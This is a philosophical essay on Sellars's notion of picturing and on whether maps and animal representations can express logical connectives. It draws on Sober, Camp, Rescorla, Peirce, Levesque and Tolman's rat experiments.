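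The formal definition makes the reason fairly clear. In "The tree is not north of the hut", there are objects for "tree" and "hut" but none for "not". If we ignore "not" and map the rest, we get a picture of the tree north of the hut, which the sentence denies. "The boulder or the tree is north of the hut" has a similar difficulty, because the function f would have to assign an object to "the boulder or the tree", and no object is one or the other without being either in particular. A generalization about lightning covers flashes that have not happened yet, so there is no definite flash to map it to.

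Such statements still signify, because "not", "or" and "whenever" have roles in inference. But Sellars's own example is puzzling. He meant the robot to illustrate picturing, yet it prints sentences that begin with "whenever", and he says it also makes "logical and mathematical moves". By the classification he introduced two decades later, it looks like an Aristotelian system, one with explicit logical vocabulary. Koons and Sachs mention robots as examples of "primitive representers", but a machine with quantifiers on its tape isn't primitive in the sense that matters for comparing it with an animal.

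The puzzle goes away if we apply "picturing" to entries on the tape instead of to the robot as a whole. "Lightning at p, t" pictures a flash. The generalization about lightning doesn't picture anything, but together with the entry for lightning it leads the robot to print "thunder" with a later time and another place, and this new entry does picture something. The generalization therefore helps the robot extend its picture, so it belongs with the method of projection. The resolutions play a similar role in action.

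A simpler robot could do without the printed generalization. Suppose engineers wire it so that printing "lightning" makes it print "thunder" directly, with the right changes of place and time, and the connection weakens whenever the thunder fails to come. In ordinary weather this robot would end up with the same basic entries as Sellars's robot, and so the same picture. But its tape would contain no quantifier, and it would move between entries by something very like association, as a Humean system does.

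The two robots would differ in what else they could do. Sellars's robot has the generalization as a separate item. With suitable wiring for logical moves, it can combine the generalization with an entry of "peace" and conclude that there was no lightning three seconds earlier. The simpler robot goes from lightning to thunder. It would need another connection to get from peace to the absence of lightning, and some way of recording that absence.

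A system can therefore picture its surroundings whether or not it has logical vocabulary. An engineer who found that a machine's states map its environment would still have to examine how the machine gets from one state to another to learn which of the two robots it was.

### Correct pictures and true statements

"Pictures, like maps, can be more or less adequate," Sellars wrote in *Science and Metaphysics*. The formal definition describes a perfect match, and actual pictures fall short of it in several ways. If the robot prints the mark for the tree before the mark for the boulder, it gets one of the three pairs wrong. If its tape also records distances, it can misplace the hut by five metres or by fifty. The robot can also leave things out. As it explores, its picture may improve because it corrects old entries and adds new ones.

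These improvements don't combine into a single scale. A tape that records thirty objects but misplaces two is more complete, but less accurate, than a tape that records three objects in the right places. Sellars gave some guidance on how to weigh such differences in *Naturalism and Ontology*, where he held that a map is essentially something for practical reasoning about "getting around in an environment". On that view, the exact position of a boulder behind a robot matters little if the robot is on its way to the hut.

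However, an incorrect picture can also lead to success. Suppose the tape puts the hut fifty metres too far north, and a steering fault once takes the robot fifty metres too far south. The robot reaches the hut by luck, but the tape's entry is still wrong.

A permanent fault is a harder case, because the entry and the steering would lead to the hut every time. We could then count the fault as part of the method of projection and call the entry correct. To call the entry wrong, we need a standard for how the robot is supposed to work, and a description of what it regularly does won't provide one. Koons and Sachs list this among the main questions about picturing, asking whether Sellars can explain what a correct picture is without confusing what happens with what ought to happen.

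Sellars acknowledged that picturing involves both facts and standards. He wrote that a machine like the robot can produce pictures mechanically, but that when we think of pictures as correct or incorrect, we treat the regularities behind them as subject, directly or indirectly, to "rules of criticism". Once the mapping is fixed, whether the entry for the hut matches its position is a question of fact. But to fix the mapping, we need a standard for deciding which of the robot's tendencies belong to its method of projection and which are faults. For a robot, the engineers' design can supply that standard.

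In a passage that Sachs quotes, Sellars wrote that truth "is not a relation", whereas picturing is a relation "between two relational systems". For Sellars, to call a statement true is to say that the rules of the language make it correct to assert. Anyone who says that "The lion is on the hill" is true is committed to the lion being on the hill, but is not also describing a link between the sentence and the lion.

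"The lion is not at the river" and "Two and two make four" can both be true, but neither pictures anything, so truth cannot be the same thing as correct picturing. Unlike truth, which is ordinarily all-or-nothing, correct picturing comes in degrees, as with the herder's map.

Truth and picturing are still closely connected for basic statements of fact. Sellars held that such a statement is correct to assert when it is correct as a picture, and he defined the correctness of the assertion in terms of the correctness of the picture. A community could agree to assert that the lion is on the hill, and reward everyone who did so, without making the statement a better picture of the valley. The truth of "The lion is not at the river" depends on the picture indirectly. The rule for "not" makes it correct to assert when "The lion is at the river" is incorrect, and that second statement is a picture.

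## What pictures and maps can say without connectives

On Sellars's account, "The lion is not at the river" pictures nothing. But a herder may be able to use a map without words to show others that the river is safe. Sometimes the arrangement of the marks is enough to convey what a logical word would. In other cases, the map's users need a convention for reading it, or the map-maker has to add a sign that doesn't represent anything in the mapped area.

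Suppose the valley has several lions and three waterholes, A, B and C, and each waterhole may or may not have a lion, regardless of the others. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. A complete map shows one of them by marking every waterhole "lion" or "no lion". A map-maker who knows less can leave waterholes blank. That gives three options for each waterhole, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 partial maps, counting the eight complete ones.

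If we count propositions by the situations in which they are true, as with Jumblese, there are 2⁸ = 256. The partial maps express 27 of them.

| Waterholes marked | Number of maps | Situations in which each map is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 |
| One | 6 | 4 |
| Two | 12 | 2 |
| Three | 8 | 1 |

"There is a lion at A or at B" is true in six situations, all but the two with no lion at either waterhole. No partial map is true in exactly six, so none expresses this proposition. A map with a lion at A is too strong because it rules out the case in which the only lion is at B, and the blank map is too weak because it allows there to be no lions.

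### Conjunction

"And" is the easiest logical word to convey without a sign. A map with lions at waterholes A and B conveys that both have lions, and like Jumblese, it needs no sign for "and". In *Mental Representations*, Sober (1976) asked whether the same is true of pictures. He paired each picture with a sentence that gives its content, and looked for an operation on pictures that matches joining their sentences with "and". Placing two pictures side by side comes close, but it usually also conveys that one scene is immediately to the right of the other. It can also give meaning to the pictures' relative size, which had none when they were apart.

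Howell (1976) questioned this idea in a reply printed directly after Sober's paper. *Logical Relations between Pictures* (Westerhoff, 2005) reports Howell's counterexample. Two pictures each show two apples side by side, so each conveys, among other things, that exactly one apple is to the right of the leftmost one. When the pictures are put together in a row, three apples are to the right of the leftmost one. A conjunction implies both of the claims it joins, but the combined picture contradicts that claim from each original.

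The counterexample depends on the word "exactly", since there is still *at least* one apple to the right of the leftmost. Sober could have replied that neither apple picture has "exactly one" in its content, because he did not count completeness as part of a picture's content. On his view, a picture of a tree in a meadow is true of a scene that also has a dog in it.

Westerhoff's solution was to distinguish conjoining two pictures from placing them side by side. He defined their conjunction as the weakest picture that implies both, with nothing else added. The conjunction of a picture of a cat and a picture of a mat shows a cat and a mat in no particular arrangement. Westerhoff admitted that such a picture is rather abstract. A painter would have to choose an arrangement, so ordinary pictures tend to convey more than "and". Maps avoid this difficulty because each waterhole already has its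 place on the paper.

Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argued that even a map is more than a conjunction. If someone moves the mark for a post office on a map, its relations to the park and the grocery store necessarily change too. Someone who keeps a list of sentences can change the one that gives the post office's location and forget to revise "The post office is closer to the park than to the grocery store."

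This is a good argument against treating a map as a list of sentences about relations. It is weaker against Ian Pratt's account, the one Camp was discussing, which treats a map as a list of symbols paired with coordinates. Such a list has only one entry for the post office, so changing that entry leaves no outdated one behind. The remaining difference is that a user of the list has to calculate which building is closer, whereas on the map that building's mark is already closer.

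### Negation and the closed reading

A map-maker using arrangement alone can rule something out only by showing something incompatible with it. Sober's example is that a picture can show that something is not a river only by showing what it is instead, such as a basketball. Bold type in Jumblese has the same limit.

The "no lion" mark is an added sign that does express a plain negation, but only for one waterhole at a time. "A and B do not both have lions" is true in six situations, so no partial map expresses it. Westerhoff's definitions lead to the same result. He defined the negation of a picture as the weakest picture that, together with the original, implies everything. If a map shows lions at both A and B, "no lion at A" and "no lion at B" each contradict it. Neither is weaker than the other, so this map has no negation among the 27.

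Map-makers can also do without the "no lion" mark by adopting the closed reading, a convention that whatever a map does not mark is absent from the place mapped. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) gives an example from the philosopher Ben Bronner. A map shows mountains north of a river and none to the south. If there are mountains on both sides, people tend to call the map inaccurate, but someone who says "There are mountains north of the river" is not wrong.

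The convention has a drawback, which is clearest when the same sheets are read both ways. On the open reading, a waterhole left blank gives no information about what is there.

| Lion marks on the sheet | Situations in which it is true, open reading | Situations in which it is true, closed reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| At A | 4 | 1 |
| At A and B | 2 | 1 |
| At A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

On the closed reading, every sheet is a complete map. The empty sheet, which conveyed nothing before, now means there are no lions at any waterhole. A map-maker who has visited only A can't draw what she knows. If she leaves B and C blank, other herders will conclude that their cattle would be safe there.

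She could shade the waterholes she hasn't visited. Each waterhole is then marked "lion", shaded or left blank, so she can again draw all 27 partial maps. Any of the three states could be the blank one, but if lions are rare and the survey is thorough, leaving "no lion" blank uses the least ink.

Ordinary maps follow the closed reading only in part. Sober noted that a map marking towns implies that there are no other towns in the area, but implies nothing about houses. Bronner's own exception is a map that shows only some national capitals, which we would call incomplete rather than wrong. Camp adds the example of a sketch map drawn to direct a guest to a party. If it shows one petrol station, just before an important turn, the guest will not infer that there are no others on the route.

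Philosophers disagree about whether the negative information is part of the map's content. For Pratt, a map as a whole is true only if it is complete. According to Aguilera's *Heterogeneous inference with maps*, Bronner distinguished what a map literally represents from what it conveys, and held that absences are only conveyed. On Bronner's view, the user infers that there are no mountains in a blank area because the map-maker would have marked them. That explanation doesn't suit a machine like Sellars's robot, which makes its own map and has no other map-maker to reason about. The robot uses the closed reading if it behaves at unmarked places as it would at places it has found to be empty.

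### Disjunction and the conditional

Sober could not find an operation on pictures that matches "or", although he said he had no "knockdown argument" that none exists. He argued that one apparent counterexample, the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, has two interpretations rather than a single disjunctive one, because viewers see a duck and then a rabbit, and never a duck-or-rabbit.

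A picture or map can convey something like "or" through its arrangement when the alternatives are next to each other. If there were only one lion, the map-maker could draw a large, blurred lion across A and B to show that it is somewhere in that area. This would not work if C lay between them, because the blur would also cover C.

Westerhoff defined the disjunction of two pictures as the weakest picture that implies whatever they both imply. If one picture shows a peach on a table and another shows the same peach on a chair, their disjunction is the peach. This sensibly describes how we look for a shared motif in several paintings. But among the 27 maps, the only one implied by both "lion at A" and "lion at B" is the blank map, so that is their disjunction. The blank map is true in all eight situations, while "lion at A or lion at B" is true in only six, so the warning about A and B is lost.

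A new kind of mark can preserve the warning. Camp repeats her suggestion from *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a map-maker could colour alternatives in stripes, or use flashing lights on an electronic map. Striped lions at A and B would mean that at least one of these waterholes has a lion. For a conditional, a solid colour could mark the "if" part and stripes the "then" part. A map with two pairs of alternatives would need two kinds of stripe, since otherwise the user could not tell which lions form a pair.

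In Camp's view, these effects come from the meanings assigned to the marks, not from how the marks combine. The stripes are still a connective in the sense used here, because they don't stand for anything at the waterholes and they turn two claims into a new one that commits the map-maker to neither. A herder who finds no lion at A will read the striped lion at B as an ordinary lion mark, which is how an English speaker reasons with "or".

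### Sets of maps and probabilities

A herder can keep several maps instead of adding a sign to one. To record that there is a lion at A or at B, she can fill a folder with the six complete maps on which this is true and assume that one of them is correct. Every proposition corresponds to a set of complete maps, so folders can express all 256 propositions.

If she then learns that there is no lion at A, she throws out the four maps that show one there. Both remaining maps show a lion at B. She has reached the conclusion of a disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", without a sign for "or" on any of the maps.

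Whether the folder amounts to a connective depends on how the herder uses it. Readers of an atlas take all its maps to be correct, so that collection works like "and". The herder discards maps until the right one is left, which gives her folder part of the role of "or". If this is all she can do, her "or" applies only to whole maps and she cannot use it to build further claims. But suppose she can also merge two folders ("or"), pick out the maps they share ("and"), and exchange a folder for the complete maps that are not in it ("not"), repeating these operations as often as she likes. On Sellars's view that meaning is role, there would then be little reason to deny that she has connectives.

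Folders soon become too large to use. With 30 waterholes there are more than a billion complete maps, and "There is a lion at A or at B" is true on about 805 million of them. The herder could use two partial maps instead, one with a lion at A and one with a lion at B, but then comparing and combining folders takes more work.

A probability distribution gives each map a number, the probability that the map is correct. Suppose the herder gives each of her six maps a probability of 1/6 and gives the other two zero. Four of the six show a lion at A and four show one at B, so the probability of a lion is 2/3 at A and 2/3 at B. The probability of a lion at at least one of them is 1. If she rules out A, the probability for B rises to 1, the same result as before.

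Because the probabilities belong to whole maps, they can represent her knowledge that at least one of A and B has a lion. Suppose she instead records only a separate probability for each waterhole, 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/2 for C, and treats the waterholes as independent. The probability that neither A nor B has a lion is then 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although she knew this was impossible. If she now learns that there is no lion at A, the probability for B stays at 2/3, although it should rise to 1.

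A distribution over whole maps preserves that knowledge, but it also contains more than "or" does. Someone can say "There is a lion at A or at B" without having a view about which is more likely, whereas a distribution always assigns a definite probability to each. Like "or", the probabilities let the herder keep possibilities open and update them, but the herder would need further operations to join claims into new ones.

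### Quantifiers and predicates

A map with lions at A, B and C shows that every waterhole has a lion, but only to someone who knows there are no other waterholes. No partial map can express "some waterhole has a lion", because that sentence is true in seven of the eight situations and no partial map is true in exactly seven.

This may seem surprising, since Sober held that every picture amounts to a claim of the form "There is something such that ...". A picture of Napoleon amounts to the claim that there is a man with a three-cornered hat and various other features. But Camp points out that a map can't show merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because the map-maker has to put the person at some location, even if only relative to other things. To show that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, the map-maker would have to place a gun with every red shirt and rely on the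 closed reading to rule out any other red shirts.

Some representations that work by arrangement do not have these limits. Sober's example is a curve on a graph that relates the length of a pendulum to its period, the time it takes to swing back and forth. The curve means that *if* any pendulum has a certain length, *then* it has the corresponding period. It expresses "all" and "if" without a separate sign for either, and would be correct even if there were no pendulums. This is possible because the axes stand for quantities rather than places in a particular valley. But the curve can only express generalizations of this form.

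Another possible explanation for the limits of maps is that they have no predicates. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi (1999) held that maps do have predicates. They compared regions of a map to names and colours to predicates, so that painting a region blue is like writing "is water" after its name. Michael Rescorla rejected this in *Predication and cartographic representation* (2009). One of his reasons was the closed reading, on which a map's only blue patch also implies that the rest of the area is dry, whereas "This region is water" implies nothing about other regions. Aguilera quotes another of his arguments, that deleting "Jack" from "Jack is hungry" leaves something neither true nor false, while deleting a mark from a map leaves a map that can still be true or false.

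Camp and Rescorla at first disagreed about how much logic a map can have. According to Aguilera, *Thinking with Maps* argued that map-makers can extend maps to represent negation, disjunction, conditionals and quantification, and then use them for deduction. Rescorla thought maps support inference through their geometry and have no logical form. By 2018 Camp agreed with him that maps lack predicates, but she gave less weight to the closed reading, because it is weak for informal maps and people often draw similar inferences from what speakers leave unsaid. Her main reason was that English predicates can apply to almost anything, whereas a mark on a map can only mean that something is at that place. She compared this with a family tree, where two lines that meet can only mean shared ancestry.

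Part of the disagreement is about the word "predicate". Rescorla and Camp use it, following Gottlob Frege, for an expression with a gap that a name can fill. Aguilera adopts Sellars's broader idea that one mark can both refer to a thing and characterize it, and in this sense maps do have a basic kind of predication. Jumblese supports her way of drawing the distinction, because deleting b's name from 𝐴𝖇 leaves 𝐴, which is still true or false. The deletion test can therefore show whether there are separate predicates, but not whether the marks can say what something is like.

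Camp's point about location can explain the trouble with quantifiers. Even if a map-maker invented a mark for "any lion", she would have to put it somewhere on the map, so she could use it only to generalize about where lions are. Here too, the absence of separate predicates doesn't explain the trouble, since Jumblese speakers can add quantifiers without adding predicates.

Blumson defends the opposite view in *Mental Maps*, that maps and languages have the same kind of structure. He observes that a few rules are enough to interpret any number of nested contour lines, because each line stands for a height one step above or below its neighbour. This resembles the way a few rules of grammar give meanings to endlessly many sentences. But whoever draws a contour map asserts the height of every line on it. Nested contours provide no way to include a claim without asserting it, whereas someone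 who says "There is a lion at A or at B" asserts neither that there is a lion at A nor that there is one at B.

### Diagrams with added signs

In the 1890s, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce devised existential graphs, which need only one added sign to express "not", "or" and "if". Writing a claim on a sheet of paper asserts it, and writing two claims asserts both. A closed curve, called a cut, denies whatever is inside it. To assert "A or B", the writer draws a cut around A, another around B, and a third around both cuts. A cut that contains A and a smaller cut around B means "if A, then B". Jumblese speakers make the same combinations with "not" and brackets. The cut replaces both because it negates and also marks how much is negated.

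A herder could draw cuts on the lion map by putting a loop around the lion at A, another around the lion at B, and a larger loop around both that avoids C. "Exactly one of A and B has a lion" is harder to draw, because it means "A without B, or B without A", which mentions each waterhole twice. A writer can repeat a letter anywhere on Peirce's sheet, because its position on the paper doesn't represent a position in space. On the map, the herder would have to draw several lions at one waterhole and put them in different loops, so the number of lion marks would no longer correspond to anything in the valley.

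Venn diagrams handle quantifiers more easily than maps do because, as Aguilera explains, their regions stand for classes of things instead of places. To show that all lions are tawny, we draw overlapping circles for lions and tawny things and shade the part of the lion circle outside the tawny circle. Shading means that a region is empty, and an X means that something is in it. Peirce joined Xs with a line to show that there is something in at least one of several regions.

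In *The Logical Status of Diagrams* (1994), Sun-Joo Shin gave exact rules for such diagrams and added lines that link whole diagrams to show that at least one of them is correct. The lines make explicit what the herder's folder conveys through an understanding about its use. Shin proved that the resulting system can express exactly what elementary logic can express using only one-place predicates, such as "is tawny", without relations such as "is heavier than". She also proved that its rules can derive every diagram that follows from a given set.

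### Vivid knowledge bases

A representation with fewer logical resources can be much easier to use. The computer scientist Hector Levesque examined this trade-off in "Making Believers out of Computers" (1986). A knowledge base is the store of information that a program uses to answer questions. Levesque called one "vivid" if it has a symbol for each object of interest, and if its symbols are connected in a certain way exactly when the corresponding objects stand in a certain relation. This is nearly the same as the perfect match in the formal definition of picturing. Like a complete map, a vivid knowledge base cannot contain the information that there is a lion at A or at B without also specifying which.

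In return, the program can answer questions quickly. To find out whether there is a lion at A or at B but none at C, it looks up three entries and combines the results. With 30 waterholes, it never needs to look up more than 30 entries, however complicated the combination of "and", "or" and "not" in the question.

Checking whether a claim follows from a knowledge base can take far longer when the knowledge base contains arbitrary combinations of these words. The simplest method goes through every complete map on which the stored sentences are true, and there may be hundreds of millions of these for 30 waterholes. Programs usually need much less work than this, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Partial maps can be slow too, because a program may have to consider a huge number of ways to fill in the blanks to check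 whether a complicated claim is true in all of them.

The program with the vivid knowledge base can use "or" in a question, although it cannot store a disjunction. The absence of connectives from its stored entries therefore does not show that the program has none. But if someone tells it only that there is a lion at A or at B, it has to guess which, record something vaguer, such as "lions nearby", or discard the information.

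## Sellars on what animals sense and represent

Sellars thought that animals without language get around using inner maps that have no stripes, cuts or other logical signs. Animals also have sensations, which contain no logical signs either, but he treated sensations very differently from maps, and only the maps are cases of representation without connectives.

### Sense impressions and perceptual takings

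Suppose a buffalo looks towards a lion lying in dry grass at dusk. Light from the lion produces a sensory state in the buffalo, which Sellars called a sense impression. The buffalo also takes there to be a lion in the grass, and moves away. This second state is a perceptual taking. If the tawny shape had been only a clump of grass, the taking would have been mistaken but the sense impression would not, because a sense impression doesn't represent anything as being there.

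Impressions and takings can vary independently. The lion produces different impressions at noon and at dusk, and the buffalo may take it to be a lion both times. A clump of grass might produce the same impression as the lion, but a buffalo that had grazed beside that clump all week would probably ignore it.

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars introduced impressions to explain why the thought of something red occurs to a person in three cases, when they see that an object is red, when an object only looks red, and when there only seems to be a red object. The cases differ in how much of the thought the person accepts. Sellars suggested that the person has the same kind of impression each time, even when nothing red is present. Impressions resemble one another in ways that correspond to the resemblances among colours, so an impression of red is more like one of orange than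 like one of green, although it isn't itself red.

This correspondence holds between a range of impressions and a range of colours, so it isn't enough to make impressions pictures, though it can make them seem like pictures. Similarly, the order of the patches on a paint chart matches the order of the paints in a shop, but the chart doesn't represent the colour of any particular house unless someone uses a patch to record that house's colour.

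Descartes counted sensing, hoping and believing as kinds of thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as a sensory-cognitive continuum, which Sellars, following Kant, rejected. Sellars classified a taking by its role, so any state with the same role would count as the same taking. An impression also has a felt character, which a description of its role seems to leave out. In a 1956 paper, Meehl and Sellars set out a view on which such "raw feels" are events in space and time that cannot be defined in the terms adequate for describing the universe before life.

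Impressions help to cause takings, but we do not perceive them. O'Shea explains that a person who looks at an apple perceives the apple itself, not the sensations of red it produces. An impression lacks "not" and "or" only trivially, as a bruise does. The thesis that a state can represent without connectives is therefore about takings, along with the memories and expectations that belong to the same map. For these states, it is a real question whether a buffalo could take there to be *no* lion at the river.

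In a lecture that O'Shea cites, Sellars held that "perceiving essentially is or involves a thinking". People can use language in their thinking, so human takings are a poor guide to animal takings. For animals, Sellars needed a kind of taking that doesn't depend on language.

### Animals as map-makers

Sellars presented *Mental Events* at a symposium in Detroit in April 1980. He wanted to know what thinking is "in the order of being", as opposed to the order in which we come to understand it. Akagi (2009) illustrates the contrast in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*. We learn about tables long before we learn about molecules, although tables depend on molecules. Similarly, philosophers may understand thought by comparing it with speech, although animals represented their surroundings long before anyone spoke. Using language as a model for an animal's states doesn't imply that the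 animal has a language.

According to section 56 of *Mental Events*, a state of an organism represents only if it belongs to a system of dispositions by which the organism "constructs maps of itself in its environment" and locates itself and its behaviour on the map. An animal makes its own map and acts on it, but doesn't look at it as a person looks at a printed map. Sellars called printed maps "parasitical", since they are maps only because people can use them.

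Akagi finds two conditions in the paper for a state to be part of such a map. Its structure must be similar to that of the thing mapped, and it must connect with the animal's other states and movements so that together they make up a strategy for finding that thing. The first condition corresponds to the matching structure that picturing requires, and the second to the method of projection. Sachs accordingly interprets picturing as a theory of the non-linguistic states that animals use to navigate.

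A map by itself doesn't make anything move. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation aus Sicht der neueren Debatte*, reconstructs how Sellars explained the link between map and movement in *Naturalism and Ontology*, using the example of a missile that adjusts its course by an inner map. A separate part of the system combines a goal with the relevant stretch of the map to produce a movement. For example, a thirsty buffalo has the goal of reaching water and its map shows the river to the east, so it moves east. Brandhoff compares this to a practical syllogism, an argument whose conclusion is an action. The comparison is helpful as long as we don't suppose that the buffalo has premises in words.

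In section 57, Sellars says that natural selection can produce such systems and that animals can inherit them, "as in the case of bees". He had already discussed bees in 1954. A honeybee that has found food dances on the comb, and the direction and length of its run correspond to the direction and distance of the food. Colonies whose dances matched the location of food did better and left more descendants. Bees dance in this pattern because it worked in the past, and no bee has to intend it. Sellars called such behaviour "pattern-governed". It differs from the regular acceleration of a falling stone because it was selected for.

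### Referring and characterizing in one state

Sections 71 and 72 contain the claim that a state can refer to an object and characterize it without having a subject and a predicate. Suppose a buffalo's brain has a group of cells for each waterhole, and each group fires quickly if there seems to be a lion there and slowly otherwise. The group that is firing determines which waterhole the state is about, and its speed determines whether the state represents that waterhole as dangerous. The state has no separate part that means "dangerous", just as Jumblese italics cannot occur without a letter. Sellars wrote in 1979 that "the map belongs to a Jumblese dialect", and so would these imaginary cells.

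Such a state does have structure in one sense. Brandhoff calls Sellars's representational states structured because we can distinguish a referential symbol from a characterizing symbol in each of them. The referential symbol stands in for an object, while the characterizing symbol, which doesn't stand in for anything, gives the state a character that corresponds to the object's character. In the buffalo, these "symbols" are two aspects of the same firing, and an experimenter could vary either while keeping the other fixed.

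Sellars explained both referring and characterizing through what the organism can do. A state refers to a certain waterhole because it has a central place in the buffalo's strategy for finding that waterhole. He gave a "perhaps surprisingly similar" explanation of characterizing, in which the organism has a strategy for finding objects of the relevant kind. The account also has to cover strategies for avoiding things, since a buffalo looks for food and water but tries to avoid lions.

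This is why section 71 describes a representational system as a "perceiving–inferring–remembering–wanting–acting organism". Sellars held that all five activities are essential to referring and characterizing. A device that responded to lions but did nothing further with its response would not represent them.

He applied the idea to the example of a rat that has learned to leap at panels with triangles painted on them. Psychologists had trained rats in much this way since about 1930, when Karl Lashley introduced a stand from which the rats jumped at printed cards. Sellars thought that such a rat represents a figure as a triangle only if the state that triggers the leap also leads to other states, such as a primitive state of representing the figure as three-sided or as having pointed edges. Otherwise the rat has a useful response to triangles but not even a primitive concept of one.

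On Akagi's reading, Sellars grants the trained rat some states that work like the whole sentence "This is triangular", but none that work like the word "triangular" in a geometer's vocabulary. This reading credits the rat that only leaps with more than Sellars did, since he denied that it represents the figure as a triangle. Akagi himself complains that Sellars is "frustratingly vague and inconsistent" about whether a rat's state can stand for a proposition.

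Dot quotation is part of the difficulty, because a rat's state can share some of the role of the English sentence without sharing all of it. Sellars allowed that the classification depends on our purposes. For example, if Germans used "oder" only for "one or the other or both", and we used "or" only for "one or the other but not both", we might still count "oder" as an •or• for some purposes. He called dot quotation "merely a useful dodge", because a state could have a definite role that no English word has. Asking whether an animal has an •or• may therefore be less informative than asking which of the transitions involving "or" it can make.

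### Humean and Aristotelian systems

A dog that has lived through many storms sees a flash and runs under the table before the thunder comes. On Sellars's account, the flash puts the dog into a lightning state, which leads to a thunder state, which leads to hiding. A herder can go from a lightning state to a thunder state in the same way. She can also reason as follows.

Whenever there is lightning, thunder follows.
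There is lightning.
So thunder will follow.

The dog has counterparts of the second and third lines but, like the simpler version of Sellars's robot, only a tendency in place of the first. Sellars's own example used smoke and fire. He called systems like the dog's Humean, after David Hume, who held that people and animals come through habit to expect one thing to follow another. Aristotelian systems are named after Aristotle, the founder of formal logic, whose syllogisms depend on words such as "all" and "no".

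The dog and the herder may take shelter at the same moment, so we can't see the difference from one storm. If both also learn that the cattle bolt whenever there is thunder, the herder can conclude on a clear day that the cattle bolt whenever there is lightning, and strengthen the fence. The dog would go from lightning to thunder to bolting cattle only after something had put it into a lightning state.

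They also differ in how they can change. If a traveller tells the herder that storms beyond the mountains are too far away to hear, she can restrict her generalization at once. The dog has no separate generalization to restrict. Its tendency weakens if it sees enough flashes without hearing thunder, and the dog may then be slow to react to a storm overhead, unless it has learned to tell near flashes from distant ones.

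The herder cannot replace all her dispositions with premises, because she needs a disposition to go from her two premises to the conclusion. If she adds a premise that permits this step, she will need another step to apply it. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a story in which Achilles keeps adding premises to satisfy a tortoise. An Aristotelian system therefore still depends on unstated dispositions to move between states, and Sellars accepted that it can also go directly from representing smoke to representing fire.

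Akagi instead locates the essential difference in whether a system represents its own transitions. He rewrites "If smoke anywhere, then fire nearby there" as a claim that one kind of representation entails another. A system that represents such an entailment can examine and correct its own habits of inference. Akagi supports this reading with Sellars's remarks on children, who first reason in accordance with entailments and only later "reason about entailments".

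Akagi's condition conflates the ability to use a generalization with the ability to ask whether one representation supports another. "Whenever there is lightning, thunder follows" is about the weather, and a system could use it as a premise without being able to ask what supports it. Sellars's robot could print "whenever" and cancel the generalization after a conflicting observation without having any entries about its own entries. A system could thus have logical complexity and still be unable to justify anything, so Akagi's condition is a better account of giving reasons than of representing conditionals.

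### Whether logic requires predicates

Sellars's link between predicates and logic, which O'Shea illustrates with negation and quantification, looks plausible for the buffalo's cells. The speed of firing doesn't exist apart from the cells that fire, so a sign for "not" could apply only to the whole state. To generalize, the buffalo would have to keep the fast firing while dropping the reference to any particular waterhole.

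Jumblese can have "not" and variables without having predicates, so both obstacles can be overcome. The buffalo would need similar devices. For example, a second group of cells might cancel the effects of the first, and another group might fire quickly without belonging to any particular waterhole. Buffalo brains could work this way, even if they don't actually do so.

Logic requires that a system be able to use the same characterizing feature in different states and to represent a claim without accepting it. For quantifiers, it also needs an element that can take the feature without standing for a particular object. Separate predicates are a convenient way to meet these requirements, but Sellars's claim is too strong if it means that negation is impossible without them.

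If Sellars were right that thinking "not" requires thoughts with subjects and predicates, evidence that an animal can do the first would also be evidence that it has the second. Jumblese is a counterexample, so a researcher would need separate evidence for each.

### Tolman's rats and the limits of "Humean"

Tolman's idea of cognitive maps, which influenced Sellars, rested partly on evidence that rats can learn without reward. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Charles Honzik, one group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day, and another group found none for the first ten days. The second group made many more errors until they began to find food, then improved almost immediately to the level of the first group. They had evidently learned a good deal about the maze without being rewarded.

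In a later experiment, from 1946, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and opened a fan of new paths. The path chosen most often led to within a few inches of where the entrance to the food box had been. The rats had never taken that path, which suggests they used a map, but they may instead have learned to head for the light, since a lamp had shone along the last stretch of the original route. Tolman distinguished narrow "strip maps", which cover a single route, from broader maps that would let an animal take a short cut.

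An animal can be Humean in Sellars's sense and also have a map, even though Tolman offered maps as an alternative to an associative theory. The theory Tolman opposed connects stimuli with responses, such as the sight of a corner with a left turn. Sellars's associations connect one representational state with another, such as a representation of lightning with one of thunder.

But "Humean" doesn't describe a genuine short cut very well. Habit can explain how a rat gets from one part of a familiar route to the next, but a rat that takes a new path towards the food can't rely on a past pairing of that path with the food. It doesn't need a premise with "if" or "all" either, because the positions on its map already determine the direction. Sellars's account of map-making allows for such steps, but his contrast between association and logic leaves them out. An animal can therefore go beyond association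 without having any connectives, so ruling out a simple habit isn't enough to show logical complexity.

### Awareness before language

In 1956 Sellars claimed that all awareness, "even of particulars", is a linguistic affair. *Mental Events* endorses innate abilities "to be aware of something as something", which a bee could have. So, taken literally, the two statements contradict each other.

O'Shea describes the later remark as a careful qualification of the 1956 one. In 1956 Sellars was criticizing Locke, Berkeley and Hume, who disagreed about general ideas but all assumed that people have an unlearned ability to be aware of specific qualities, such as a shade of red, simply by having sensations. By 1981 he accepted unlearned abilities of this general kind but still denied that sensation is enough for awareness. In Sellars's view, a bee is aware of food only because its states belong to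 a whole system for finding food.

A narrower claim from 1956 also survives. Two sections after the famous sentence, Sellars wrote that the main point of his view was to deny any awareness of "logical space" before language. Logical space is a structure of claims that support or exclude one another, within which people can ask for reasons. A bee can be aware of food without being aware of logical space. On the simplest reading, Sellars gave up the sweeping sentence but kept this claim and his reason for thinking that sensation alone is never awareness of something *as* something.

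Akagi attributes to Robert Brandom and Ulf Hlobil the worry that Sellars's *Mental Events* restores the Myth of the Given. Sellars holds that to call something knowledge is to place it among reasons, which an ordinary causal description cannot do. An animal's state is part of the causal order, so if Sellars classifies it as a •this is triangular•, he seems to treat a merely causal state as a move in reasoning.

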